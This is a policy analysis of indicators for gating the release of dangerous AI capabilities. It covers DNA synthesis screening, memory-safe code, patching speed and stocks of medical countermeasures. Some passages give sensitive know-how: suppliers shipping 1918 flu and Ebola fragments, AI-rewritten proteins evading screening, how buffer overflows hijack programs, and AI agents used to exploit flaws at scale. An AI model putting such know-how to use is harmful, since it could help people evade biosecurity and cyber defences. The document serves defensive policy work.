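Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus in the name of a fictitious organisation with no laboratory. Zakaria and colleagues report that 36 of 38 suppliers shipped material, including 12 of the 13 that belonged to the consortium, and that the fragments were enough to reconstruct the virus's genome. Thus 5% of all the suppliers and 8% of the consortium's members stopped the order.

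Reporting the consortium's share of capacity as "80% screened" would therefore have given almost no indication of whether this order would fail. The result covers only one virus and a small set of suppliers, and companies may have improved since. Some specialists also stress, according to Epstein and colleagues' history of screening, that obtaining DNA is only the first step of a complicated process. IFP says that people hotly debated the methods of a 2025 study with a similar finding, probably the same study. But IFP's contributors worked on one unpublished test and reviewed two others, from 2023 and 2024, and they say that these tests supported the general conclusion. They also had a short fragment of the Ebola genome shipped to their shared office in 2025, and the supplier asked no questions.

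A Microsoft-led study published in *Science* in October 2025 tested whether screening software could detect dangerous proteins after AI design tools had rewritten them. According to IFP, design tools from about 2023 could already produce versions that the software missed, and developers have since patched the software. The danger may have been smaller than this suggests, because a few harmless proteins rewritten in a similar way did not reliably keep working in the laboratory. On this evidence, IFP ranks AI-assisted evasion below the simpler problem that many suppliers don't screen at all.

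Zakaria and colleagues cite later tests in which the patched tools varied in performance and still had trouble recognising fragments of AI-redesigned sequences. In November, Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) wrote for Sentinel Bio, in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, that recent AI agents may have made many screening protocols inadequate without further patches. They added that checking only gene-length orders is no longer enough, because laboratories have become better at assembling genomes from short pieces. A supplier's screening can therefore become less effective even if its procedures and its contribution to the share of orders screened stay the same.

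### An attacker who chooses the supplier

If 190 of 200 suppliers screened their orders, coverage would be 95%. If screening stopped 90% of the dangerous orders it examined, then by the earlier formula an attacker who picked a supplier at random and tried once would have about an 86% chance of being stopped. An attacker who knew which ten suppliers didn't screen could avoid screening by ordering from one of them.

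Most attackers would fall somewhere in between, and many would try again after a refusal. IFP describes a model, built with the biosecurity expert Rocco Casagrande, that follows an attacker through these steps: choosing a supplier, passing or failing the screening, possibly attracting the police, and trying again. A simplified version shows what matters. Let *s* be the chance that a given order is stopped, and *r* the chance that a refusal ends the attempt for good, either because the supplier alerts the police or because the attacker gives up. If attackers otherwise continue until they succeed, then

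share of attackers stopped = *sr* / (1 − *s*(1 − *r*))

With 95% coverage and 90% effectiveness, the results are:

| Attacker's knowledge | Every refusal ends the attempt | Half of refusals do | One in ten does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot tell who screens | 86% | 75% | 37% |
| Finds a non-screening supplier on half of tries | 43% | 27% | 7% |
| Always knows who doesn't screen | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Coverage is 95% in every cell. The share of orders screened does not measure what suppliers do after a refusal or how much an attacker can learn beforehand, both of which matter enormously.

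Specialists disagree about how much partial coverage helps. Zakaria and colleagues say that risk still depends on the least strict suppliers, and ChinaTalk warns that one poorly regulated supplier can give everyone a way around screening. IFP rejects this weakest-link view. In its model, raising coverage from 10% to 20% achieves almost nothing, but protection rises quickly once coverage passes 50 or 60%, if attackers can't tell which suppliers screen. IFP compares this with LoJack, a hidden tracking device for cars. Car theft fell sharply in the American cities that adopted LoJack, although fewer than 2% of cars had it, because thieves couldn't tell which ones did.

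The analogy is imperfect because a professional thief steals many cars and will probably meet a tracker eventually, whereas someone building a weapon may need only one successful purchase. A refused order also sets an attacker back little if the supplier doesn't report it. IFP is right that ambiguity helps, and the table's first row shows how much. But a gate that assumes ambiguity needs evidence that attackers don't know which suppliers screen, and some policies make this easier to find out. The Johns Hopkins list named companies that claimed to screen, and federally funded researchers will have to know which suppliers are certified. A company missing from such a list may still screen, but it is an obvious place for an attacker to start.

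IFP's target illustrates the gap between coverage and protection. Besides 80% coverage, IFP wants 90% of suppliers to identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. This presumably means 90% of those that screen, since the others identify nothing. If both targets were met, a single order for a dangerous sequence placed at random would fail only 72% of the time. IFP says there is nothing special about exactly 80%, and it wants other defences alongside screening.

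### Measuring blind orders instead

A gate should therefore measure the detection rate in blind orders across all the suppliers an attacker could use. Testers would place realistic but safe orders without telling suppliers they were tests, and count how many were delivered. The suppliers tested have to include those in countries with no screening law and those that sell short pieces of DNA. Benchtop machines need a separate check, in which testers try to print a test sequence.

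Each supplier should count equally, because weighting the results by sales volume would repeat the problem with the consortium's 80%. An equal average can still hide the ten suppliers that ship everything, so the gate also needs a limit on how many suppliers fail. The testers can publish these totals without naming the companies, so that attackers don't learn which ones failed.

A supplier could score perfectly by refusing every unusual order, which would harm vaccine researchers. The testers should therefore include legitimate orders and record how many the supplier wrongly refuses or delays. They should also record whether it reports dangerous orders, since the table above shows that refusal alone may achieve little. They would have to repeat the test when AI design tools improve.

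Parts of this measurement are feasible. In its response to the executive order, the Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC, 2025) advised outside assessors to start with sequence screening, for which NIST was developing test data, and asked the government to support measurable standards for the other parts of the process. Testing sequence screening would show whether the software works, but not whether a company acts on its warnings. NIST's adversarial tests under the new American policy could examine both, but they will concentrate on software and suppliers seeking certification, while an attacker would look for a supplier that never applied.

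Screening every order would still leave other routes open. IFP considers live pathogens about as important to secure as synthetic DNA, because someone who already has one can modify it without building a genome from scratch. Gronvall, quoted by 王, similarly says there are many ways to alter DNA without synthesising it from scratch. She wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would still help if an attacker got past suppliers' screening.

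## Share of critical software written in memory-safe languages

Memory-safe languages prevent many software flaws. A rule based on them might allow a dangerous AI capability to be released once 80% of the code in critical programs was written in such languages. Anyone can measure this share for public code. But either the share or the number of exploitable flaws can change a lot while the other barely changes.

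### Writing past the end of a buffer

Suppose a program sets aside 16 bytes of memory (a buffer) for a user's name, and an attacker sends 24. If the program is written in C, it copies all 24 unless its author remembered to check the length. The last eight bytes overwrite whatever comes next in memory, which might be the address of the instructions the program will run next. In that case, an attacker who chooses those eight bytes well can take over the program.

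Rust, a newer language that can replace C and its relative C++, checks whether a write fits inside the buffer and stops the program if it doesn't, so an attacker can crash the program this way but not take control of it. Rust also prevents *use-after-free* errors, in which a program keeps using a piece of memory after giving it up, when an attacker may have filled it with something else. Its compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program, rejects code in which this could happen.

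Programmers can suspend some of these protections inside blocks marked "unsafe", which they need to control hardware or call C libraries. Inside those blocks, programmers must prevent memory errors themselves.

Memory errors used to make up most of the serious flaws in some large C and C++ programs. CISA's *Exploring Memory Safety in Critical Open Source Projects* (2024), a study by the US cybersecurity agency with the FBI and agencies in Australia and Canada, quotes a 2022 estimate of "roughly 60 to 70 percent" for web browsers and operating-system kernels. For Google's Android, The Tech Tribune's *Android Moves to Rust; Cuts Memory Vulnerabilities by 68%* gives 76% in 2019. As recently as August 2026, Arvinte and Cornelius's *IDEAS for TRACTOR* said that memory errors account for up to 70% of high-severity flaws. But Android's share has fallen so far since 2019 that a release gate shouldn't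 assume 70% for software in general.

### Which software counts as critical

CISA and its partners examined 172 open-source projects and found memory-unsafe code in 90 of them, or 52%. Across all the projects, 55% of lines were in memory-unsafe languages, but these lines are very unevenly spread. Half of the projects have 25 or fewer, while the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs on most servers, has almost 25 million.

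The 55% unsafe share is probably too high. The list includes projects called linux, kvm, linux-yocto and linux-yocto-contrib, each with 23 to 26 million lines, 95 or 96% of them in memory-unsafe languages. They look like four copies of the same kernel. Counting the kernel once lowers the unsafe share to about 43%, so a gate that required less than 50% would open only if the auditor excluded the copies. CISA also counted test code that users never run, and did not check the accuracy of the tool that sorted lines by language.

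A working group of the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, compiles the list of critical projects by combining an automatic score with expert judgement. The group warns that its score favours projects very active on certain code-hosting sites, and that some low-scoring projects are critical. The 172 projects include a home-automation system and many small JavaScript packages, some with only a few hundred lines of code, none of it unsafe. If the group added 100 more packages like these, the share of projects with unsafe code would drop from 52% to 33%. Whoever draws up the list therefore has a lot of control over when a gate opens.

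Closed-source software is a bigger omission. The study leaves out Windows and much of the software that runs power stations and medical devices because outsiders cannot read the code. An auditor would have to get access from the manufacturers or accept their figures.

A project with no memory-unsafe code of its own can still have memory errors when people run it, because it depends on code from other projects. Ansible, a tool for managing servers, has no memory-unsafe code, but the eight packages it depends on contain about 19,000 lines of it. CISA traced such dependencies for only three projects and called a complete analysis difficult and "possibly intractable".

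### Android and the age of code

Google reduced Android's memory-safety flaws by concentrating on using memory-safe languages for new code, without rewriting most of its old code. The number of these flaws fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024 (The Hacker News, 2025), and their share of all Android flaws fell from 76% to 24%. *Rust in Android*, by Google's Vander Stoep (2025), reports that this share dropped below 20% in 2025. Even then, Google's own Android developers were adding only slightly more Rust than C++.

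This worked because most flaws are in recent code, and they become rarer as the code ages and people find and fix them. Writing new code in a memory-safe language therefore prevents most new flaws, while the old ones gradually disappear.

Suppose a team has 10 million lines of C++ and finds and fixes half of the remaining memory flaws every two years. From now on it writes only Rust, adding a million lines a year. Ignoring the few memory flaws in the Rust, the figures would be:

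| Years after the switch | C++ as a share of all code | Memory flaws left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 83% | 50% |
| 4 | 71% | 25% |
| 6 | 63% | 12.5% |

After six years, most of the code is still C++, but seven eighths of the memory flaws are gone. A gate that required 80% of all code to be memory-safe would take 40 years to open. The share of *new* code that is memory-safe is therefore the better measure of progress, but it reaches 100% in the first year, when most of the old flaws are still there. A gate should require that share to stay high for several years, or also include a direct count of the flaws.

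A more serious problem with relying on new code is that the table is based on a constant rate of finding old flaws, and Google's data come mostly from a period when finding them took a lot of skilled work. A model that can search old code with little human effort would raise that rate, and it is the kind of model a gate would hold back. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* notes that Anthropic's Mythos could find and exploit previously unseen flaws in long-standing, essential software. If the team in the example began with 10,000 memory flaws, 1,250 would remain after six years, and an attacker with such a model might find many of them. For this kind of capability, the amount of old unsafe code still in use matters more than Android's experience suggests.

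Google's evidence that Rust itself prevents memory flaws is much stronger. Vander Stoep reports one potential memory flaw in about 5 million lines of Android's Rust code, which Google fixed before release. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with roughly 1,000 per million in Android's C and C++ code. One flaw is a tiny sample, and people have had less time to search the Rust code. But even if Google had missed 99 of every 100 flaws in the Rust code and none in the C and C++, the Rust code would still have a fiftieth as many flaws per line.

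Companies also have reasons to switch that don't depend on a gate. Google's developers spent about 25% less time reviewing changes in Rust than in C++, and had to reverse medium and large changes about a quarter as often. Unlike a DNA supplier that starts screening, a software company that adopts Rust may save money once its programmers have learned it.

### Translating old code by machine

DARPA (2024), the US military's research agency, identified the main obstacle as the quantity of existing C code, written since the 1970s and now running in everything from smartphones to space vehicles. Its TRACTOR programme (Translating All C to Rust) aims to automate the rewriting and produce Rust as good as a skilled developer would write. A team at MIT Lincoln Laboratory tests the results. One of the groups it funds, a team from four universities, received $5 million, according to *Translating Legacy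 Code for a Safer Future* (Barrett-Wilt, 2025).

Arvinte and Cornelius lead Intel's work in the programme. They tried their tool on 80 small C projects of 150 to 3,000 lines, feeding test results back to the AI model as it worked. Of the translations, 70 passed every test with one model and 75 with another.

They also translated a much larger program of about 112,000 lines, a command-line example built on the Git library libgit2. This time they withheld the existing tests to find out how hard the result would be to repair. The translation compiled without any unsafe blocks, but it didn't work. The command that shows who last changed each line of a file crashed immediately, because the program compared the addresses of two pieces of data instead of their contents. The model had also left some functions empty, which the compiler accepted. With eight hours of work and about $6.50 of further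 AI use, a person got that command working and the program's benchmark running without a crash.

The largest example so far is Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to translate 535,496 lines of code to Rust from Zig, a language that, like C, leaves memory management to the programmer. The work took 11 days in May 2026, with up to 64 copies of the model running at once, some writing code and others checking it for mistakes. Sumner estimated that three engineers who knew Bun well would have needed about a year. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so he has an interest in presenting the project as a success, but he published the code and a long list of what went wrong.

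At Anthropic's public prices, the port would have cost about $165,000, or 31 cents a line. Intel's translation of the libgit2 program cost only about 2 cents a line before repairs. CISA's 172 projects contain about 103 million lines of memory-unsafe code, counting the Linux kernel once. Translating them all at these prices would cost between $2 million and $32 million. This is a very rough extrapolation, since kernels and browsers are harder to translate and the cheaper translation crashed. Still, price no longer looks like the main obstacle, and checking the translated code is likely to take much more of people's time.

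### What to check in a translated program

If maintainers widely adopted machine translation, the share of memory-safe code could jump within months. Before counting this as progress, an auditor would need to know how much of the new code is in unsafe blocks. Galois' *CRISP & CLEAR* reports that existing tools that translate C by fixed rules, such as c2rust, produce only unsafe Rust. Because CISA counted all Rust as memory-safe, a project translated this way could go from 0% to 100% memory-safe by CISA's count without any of its memory errors being fixed.

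Counting unsafe blocks is an improvement but isn't enough. About 4% of Bun's Rust is in such blocks, a similar proportion to Android's. *Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026), a summary of a bug report from May, describes a function that Bun's code presented as safe although it could leave the program using memory that was no longer valid. The proposed fix, marking the function as unsafe, would have made the labels more accurate but raised the count of unsafe code. A gate that penalised every use of the label would therefore discourage honest labelling.

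The result also depends on which languages count as unsafe. CISA's list of unsafe languages omits Zig, so CISA's method would have counted Bun as mostly memory-safe before the port, and the port would barely have changed Bun's score. Yet the last Zig version of Bun alone fixed several use-after-free errors.

A translation can also introduce mistakes unrelated to memory. The Bun team knows of 19 things that the port broke, all since fixed. In one case, the original code had an instruction inside a check. Zig ran the check in every version of the program, but the Rust equivalent runs only in developers' test versions, so the instruction was missing from the version that users would get. This was not unsafe in Rust's sense, but it could have caused a serious security flaw if the missing instruction had been a password check.

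Bun was unusually well placed to catch such mistakes. Its test suite had over a million checks and was written in a different language from the program, so the same tests could run on both versions. Much old C code has no comparable tests. AI may also help write them. Arvinte and Cornelius had Claude Mythos Preview write tests for 68 small C libraries, and these exercised 88% of the code's possible branches on average. However, none of the libraries had more than 3,500 lines, and tests derived from a program's current behaviour can preserve an old security flaw.

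Finally, an auditor has to establish whether anyone is using the translated version. Bun's developers merged the Rust code on 14 May, and Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code began using it on 17 June. The programmer Simon Willison confirmed this by finding the names of 563 Rust files in his own copy of Claude Code (Willison, 2026). The first stable release for everyone else came on 20 August. In the 14 weeks between the merge and that release, anyone measuring Bun's public code would have found Rust, while people who installed the standard version got Zig. Even after a release, the old version stays in use until people update.

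Some software may never move to a memory-safe language. Arvinte and Cornelius point out that code which controls hardware directly cannot be written entirely in safe Rust, and that some simple devices don't support Rust at all. A manufacturer can also rewrite the software for its next router but leave the old code on the millions already in people's homes.

### Flaws that safe languages don't prevent

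CISA counted no memory-unsafe code in the logging library Log4j. Yet Log4j was the source of Log4Shell, one of the most serious software flaws of the past decade, which let attackers run their own code on a server by getting it to log a specially written line of text. The library was working as designed, and a memory-safe language doesn't prevent a dangerous design.

Android's figures suggest that other security flaws do not decline along with memory errors. Memory flaws fell from 223 in 2019, or 76% of the total, to nearly 50 in 2024, or 24%. These figures imply that other flaws may have doubled, from about 70 to about 150, although Google may simply have searched harder or had more code to search.

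However, counting flaws may understate the benefit of removing memory errors. Vander Stoep argues that memory errors are especially useful to attackers, who can combine several to get past other defences. A program without them might be much harder to attack even if it has as many other flaws as before.

Attackers may not need a software flaw if they can trick an employee into revealing a password or find a database left open to the internet. CSIS says AI has already made phishing much more effective, and it is concerned about old control systems at water and electricity companies. It also cites experts who warn that more than 10% of AI-written code introduces new vulnerabilities. Faster, AI-assisted programming could therefore add logic flaws even as the memory-safe share of new code rises.

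How much this indicator should count in a cyber gate depends on whether the flaws the gated model finds are memory errors or logic errors. Claude models found both kinds in these translation projects. Copies of Claude reviewing Bun's new code caught a use-after-free, a memory error, where Rust handed memory to a C library. In Intel's libgit2 translation, another Claude model found the faulty comparison, a logic error. A few bugs in newly translated code are weak evidence of what models would find in the software that hospitals and banks run.

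The 1,094 confirmed flaws from Anthropic's open-source scan would be a much better sample. A shift to memory-safe languages would remove most of the flaws such a model can exploit if 70% of them were memory errors, but only a fifth if 20% were. A developer that wants to use this indicator should therefore publish its model's confirmed findings by type of flaw and by age of code. Readers could use the age of the code to tell whether protecting new code is enough, or whether the model mostly finds flaws that people have overlooked for years.

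## Time to patch software flaws

Even with memory-safe languages, people still have to find and repair many flaws one at a time. The speed of repair could serve as a readiness indicator, since many companies already track it and the telecoms company Verizon publishes figures every year. A gate might open once a typical organisation installs patches for serious flaws within 14 days. However, the published figures measure different parts of the repair process, and some leave out systems that nobody ever repairs. Attackers have also become faster. In late summer 2026, one attacker used AI agents to break into 440 servers within a week of the manufacturer's first public warning, so an owner could have been breached while still within a 14-day target.

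### From discovery to installation

Repairing a software flaw has five stages. Someone discovers the flaw, someone reports it to the maintainer, the maintainer writes a fix, the maintainer releases it, and everyone who runs the software installs it. In the strict sense, *time to patch* means only the time taken by the last stage.

AI has sped up the discovery of software flaws the most. In June 2026, the public CVE catalogue gained more than 3.5 times as many high- and critical-severity flaws as in the busiest month before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress.

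Reporting has not kept up with discovery, because checking a finding takes human time. By 2 November, Anthropic's public dashboard (2026) listed 37,966 candidate flaws in open-source software, of which outside security firms had reviewed 6,376. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), Anthropic said in October that it was "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings". By then it had sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked to receive everything.

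Unchecked reports reach maintainers sooner, but the maintainers must then work out which flaws are real. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had published 34 of Anthropic's reports by early November. Of these, they had rejected 19 as not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low-severity flaws and not yet assessed nine.

An organisation can write fixes quickly when it is repairing its own code. Anthropic reported in May that Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. Business customers of an Anthropic security tool patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic says open-source flaws are patched more slowly because the projects rely on volunteers and the flaws go through a formal process of private disclosure.

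AI is less likely to have shortened the last stage. Ee and Kraprayoon point out that administrators have to test a patch before installing it and keep their services running in the meantime. Haste is also risky. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted airports around the world.

### Flaws that have no fix yet

Time to patch is counted only once a fix is available, so it leaves out flaws that have none. An indicator based only on installation could therefore look excellent while thousands of known flaws have no fix. Anthropic's dashboard gives some idea of how many there are. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, copied its first figures to a security mailing list in May. Garrity (2026), who works for VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, recorded a later count in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts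 Are Starting to Trickle In*. He also counted the fixes in Anthropic's ledger, a public list with an entry for each finding.

| Date (2026) | Reported to maintainers | Patched, according to the dashboard | Fixed, according to the ledger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 1,596 | 97 | – |
| Early September | – | 421 | 202 |
| 2 November | 5,087 | 629 | 217 |

These totals cover flaws of every severity and findings from several Claude models. They stop at the fourth stage because Anthropic counts a flaw as patched once the maintainer releases a fix, whether or not anyone has installed it.

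According to the dashboard, the share of reported flaws that had been patched doubled from 6% to 12%. But the number of unpatched flaws also grew, because between May and November maintainers patched about three flaws a day and received about 21 new reports a day. At that pace of patching, they would need almost four years to clear the existing reports, even if no more arrived. Many of the reports may be false alarms, however, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 to maintainers without an outside check.

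Following one batch of flaws is also fairer to maintainers than taking a percentage of all reports, which includes flaws reported only recently. By November, the 1,596 flaws on the May dashboard had all been reported more than five months earlier. Even if all 629 patches were for flaws in that batch, maintainers would have fixed only 39% of it. The true share could be higher if Anthropic missed some unannounced repairs or if many of the 1,596 were duplicates. The hypothetical gate described earlier required 80% after 90 days, but only for serious flaws, which maintainers probably fix first.

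Severity ratings depend on who assigns them. Garrity found that, among findings rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. A release gate limited to high or critical flaws would therefore cover far fewer flaws if it used the maintainers' ratings.

The dashboard and the ledger also give different counts of repairs. From September to November, the dashboard's count rose by 208 and the ledger's by 15. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) uses the ledger's 217 fixes to argue that the programme is failing. VulnCheck competes for attention in the same field, and the lower number may reflect slow record-keeping. But whoever applies a gate would have to choose between a patched share of 12% and one of 4%, and Anthropic's pages don't reconcile them.

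The denominator can also change. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the total reported to maintainers fell between October and November because the company had found many duplicates and stopped counting them. The correction was reasonable, but it raised the percentage patched without any more flaws being fixed.

Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* replaces the 90-day deadline with 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others, with a possible 14-day extension. The change applies to flaws Anthropic reports from 1 January 2027. After the deadline, Anthropic aims to publish details even if no fix exists. The shorter deadline may make some maintainers work faster, but those who can't will have more flaws made public before they have a fix. A gate that excluded serious flaws until they were 90 days old would then exclude some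 that had been public for up to two months.

### Why a median misleads

Suppose a company has to install a fix on 100 systems and eventually patches 60. The other 40 never get the fix, perhaps because nobody remembers they exist or because they control machinery that can't stop.

| Days since the fix came out | Systems patched | Systems still open |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 8 | 20 | 80% |
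| 12 | 30 | 70% |
| 45 | 50 | 50% |
| 90 | 60 | 40% |
| 365 | 60 | 40% |

The company's repair records contain completion dates for only 60 of the 100 systems, and half of those 60 were patched by day 12. The company can therefore truthfully report a median of 12 days, but the median over all 100 systems is 45 days, and 40 are still open to attack after a year. If the company had patched only 49 systems, there would be no overall median, because more than half of the systems would never have received the fix.

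Worse, the reported median can improve when the company repairs fewer systems. If staff abandoned the 20 slowest repairs, only 40 systems would have a completion date, and the median for those would be 8 days instead of 12. This would count as progress under a gate based on closed repairs, even though 60 systems would remain unpatched instead of 40.

The remedy is to report the last column of the table, which statisticians call a *survival curve*. Medical researchers use these curves to show the share of patients still alive over time after treatment. Here the curve shows the share of systems that still have the flaw at each point after the fix came out. Its slope shows how fast owners patch, and the level at which it flattens shows the share of systems that are never patched.

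A survival curve can also include recent cases whose outcome is still unknown. Suppose a second company with 100 systems received the fix 12 days ago and has patched 40 of them. On day 12, 130 of the two companies' 200 systems are still open, or 65%. After that, only the first company has data. Its open systems fall from 70 on day 12 to 50 on day 45, so five sevenths remain open. Multiplying 65% by five sevenths gives an estimate that 46% of systems are still open on day 45. This method, called the Kaplan–Meier estimate, uses the second company's early results without assuming that its 60 open systems were patched or never will be.

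### How fast organisations patched in 2025

Verizon's yearly report on data breaches has the best-known figures on patching. Its 2026 edition tracks fixes for flaws in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, which lists flaws that attackers have already used. Civilian federal agencies must fix these flaws by deadlines CISA sets, but private companies don't have to. CyberScoop reports that the more than 13,000 organisations in Verizon's study fully fixed only 26% of the listed flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43.

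The 43-day median presumably covers only the flaws that organisations fully fixed, like the 12 days in the example. If organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws, a median over all of them wouldn't exist, because more than half never reached a full fix. The fall from 38% to 26% is therefore the more informative result.

*Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) describes an analysis by Qualys, a security company, of more than a billion anonymised repair records from four years, which Qualys also supplied to Verizon. The analysis tracks the share of instances (one flaw on one system) still open over time after CISA lists the flaw. In 2025, 35% were still open after 28 days, up from 27% in 2024, and the share levelled off at 9%. The median time from detecting an instance to closing it stayed at 9 days, so the median alone did not show the deterioration.

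| Published figure | Clock starts | Clock stops | Systems never repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's average of two weeks | Probably when the maintainer receives the report | When a fix exists | Not covered |
| Verizon's median of 43 days | When an organisation detects the flaw | When it has fully patched the flaw | Probably left out |
| Qualys's median of 9 days | When an organisation detects an instance | When it closes that instance | Probably left out |
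| Qualys's 35% still open | When CISA lists the flaw | After 28 days | Counted |

None of these clocks starts when the fix comes out, so none measures time to patch in the strict sense.

Even a survival curve can hide a growing problem, because it shows the share of instances still open and not the number. Over the four years, the number of instances in Qualys's data grew from 68.7 million to 527.3 million. The share still open after 28 days fell from 45% to 35%, but the number rose from 31 million to 184 million. Some of this growth may come from Qualys gaining customers or CISA listing more flaws. But even if the number of vulnerable systems did grow close to sixfold, a gate based on the share alone would have shown an improvement.

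Abbasi reports Verizon's suggestion that these data may reveal a "speed of light" for patching, a limit on the speed of any process that relies on human review and approval. Qualys sells automated patching, so it has an interest in that conclusion. The evidence for a fixed limit is not very strong, and a shortage of staff would explain the data just as well. Organisations became faster in both 2023 and 2024 and slowed down only in 2025, when the number of instances grew by 78%.

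The average organisation is probably worse at patching than the data suggest, because some of the data come from companies like Qualys and Tenable, whose customers have at least bought a tool for finding flaws. The data are also too old to show the effect of the newest AI models. Verizon's report covers breaches up to October 2025, according to Positive Technologies' *Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026). Anthropic announced Mythos Preview about six months later. Even before that, attackers got in by exploiting a software flaw in 31% of breaches, which made this the most common way in for the first time.

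### How fast attackers move

*Time to exploit* is the time from a flaw's public disclosure to its first known use in an attack. It is negative if the attack came first. A 2026 case shows how short this time has become and why a single number can't describe it.

PaperCut, whose software schools and other organisations use to manage printing, published a warning about serious flaws on 27 August. Beazley Security's *Critical RCE Vulnerabilities in PaperCut NG/MF* (2026) dates the earliest known attack to 26 August, so the time to exploit was minus one day. An emergency patch followed on 28 August, and CISA added the flaws to its list on 31 August. A deadline or survival curve that starts at the listing therefore leaves out at least five days of attacks.

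The larger wave of attacks came after the patch. GreyNoise, a company that monitors attacks across the internet, tracked one attacker who began using hundreds of AI agents to work on the PaperCut flaws on 31 August. The attacker broke into a first real server in just under four hours. The full campaign began the next day and reached 11 organisations in 26 seconds. By the end of 2 September, the attacker had broken into at least 440 servers belonging to 395 identified organisations in 48 countries. An owner who installed the patch within five days would have met almost any existing target for patching speed, but might already have been hacked.

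Some owners who patched at once were still exposed. Researchers at the security company watchTowr found a way around the first patch, and PaperCut had to issue a second. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *PaperCut security advisory (AV26-858)* (2026) lists every version before the second patch as affected. In most patching statistics, a company that installed only the first patch would appear fully patched.

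Attackers may not need to wait for a public warning. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes Anil Madhavapeddy, who helps maintain the OCaml programming language. Madhavapeddy found that his AI agents could work out how to exploit a flaw before a public patch existed, when he knew only roughly what the flaw was about. Willison, commenting on this, said that such speed seems incompatible with the usual open-source practice of keeping a flaw secret while maintainers prepare a fix. This is one developer's account of one flaw, and it doesn't show how often the method fails. But if a rumour is often enough to produce an exploit, the dangerous period begins when news of a flaw starts to circulate, possibly weeks before any measurement of patching time begins.

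Average time to exploit, like average patching time, is easy to misread. A reader's comment under Schneier's post gives the mean as minus seven days and attributes it to an M-Trends report, an annual review of cyberattacks. Even if that figure is right, it doesn't imply that attackers usually have a week's lead on a newly discovered flaw. The mean can include only flaws that someone has exploited, and a few attacks that stayed secret for months can lower it a lot. Most flaws are never counted. VulnCheck has traced 442 CVEs to Anthropic's work and knows of attacks on only two of them.

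### Unpatched systems when the exploit arrives

A gate needs to compare the two speeds. The natural measure is the share of exposed systems still unpatched when a working exploit appears. Let *S*(*t*) be the survival curve, the share of systems still open *t* days after the fix came out, and let *T* be the day on which a working exploit appears. Then

share exposed = *S*(*T*)

If the exploit appears before the fix does, the share is 100%.

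Suppose exploits used to appear on day 45, when half of the company's 100 systems were still open. The company then doubles its patching speed, so it reaches each level in the table in half the time and its reported median falls from 12 days to 6. But exploits now appear on day 4, when 80% of its systems are still open, as many as used to be open on day 8. The share exposed when exploits appear has risen from 50% to 80% despite the faster patching. More speed can't bring that share below 40% until the company also finds and patches the systems it has been missing.

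Qualys's data contain a rough version of this measure. In 2025, organisations had still not patched 87.9% of instances when CISA listed the flaw as exploited, up from 83.4% in 2024. The real share at the time of the first attack was probably higher, because CISA lists flaws only after attacks have begun. The 2025 share is far too high to pass a gate that requires fewer than half of exposed systems to be unpatched at that point.

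When attackers strike before a fix exists, as they did with PaperCut, *S*(*T*) is 100% for everyone. A hospital that patches within two days of the fix gets the same score as one that takes two months. The gate would therefore also have to measure how long systems stay vulnerable after the exploit appears, for example as the average number of days in the first month.

Both measures require a count of all exposed systems, including those whose owners have forgotten them. A share can't be calculated from GreyNoise's total of 440 servers, because it doesn't include the PaperCut servers that were safe by 1 September. Unpatched systems also aren't all equally vulnerable. In at least one case, a filter run by the internet company Cloudflare stopped the PaperCut attacker, and GreyNoise saw the attacker gain full control of the wider network at only 12 of the victims. Testing whether an attack would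 succeed is more informative than recording which version is installed.

The gate also shouldn't use past exploit times, because releasing the gated model could shorten them. Before release, testers could give the model newly issued patches in an isolated laboratory, record how long it takes to produce a working attack, and use that time as *T*. If the model needs four hours, most systems would have to install a fix within four hours of it being issued. Only automatic updates could plausibly achieve this, and they leave owners almost no time to catch a faulty patch like CrowdStrike's.

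## Stockpiles of medical countermeasures

If an attacker gets past DNA screening and releases a pathogen, people will at first depend on the drugs, vaccines and protective equipment already stockpiled. A biological gate could therefore require a country to hold, say, 90 days of respirators for its essential workers before a developer releases a model that helps design pathogens. Governments already count their stockpiles, but a stock that sounds large may last only a few days, and much of it may expire before anyone needs it.

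### From boxes to days of supply

Vaccines and drugs are easiest to compare in treatment courses, because one person may need several doses. Other units can be hard to interpret. BioSpace's *Big Pharma Tight-Lipped on Details of API Stockpile Deals* (2026) reports that Merck promised an American reserve 3.5 tons of the active ingredient for the antibiotic ertapenem. Once made into finished medicine, that is enough for more than 300,000 ten-day courses at the usual adult dose of one gram a day.

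Workers use up protective equipment every day, so the natural measure is how long it lasts:

days of supply = usable stock / (workers × items per worker per day)

Suppose a country owns 100 million N95 respirators, which are disposable masks that filter out at least 95% of airborne particles. The country has five million essential workers in hospitals, power stations, water plants and food supply, and each uses two respirators a day. The stock lasts ten days, or eight if a fifth of it has expired. In a 90-day outbreak, the 80 million unexpired respirators could protect only 9% of the workers throughout.

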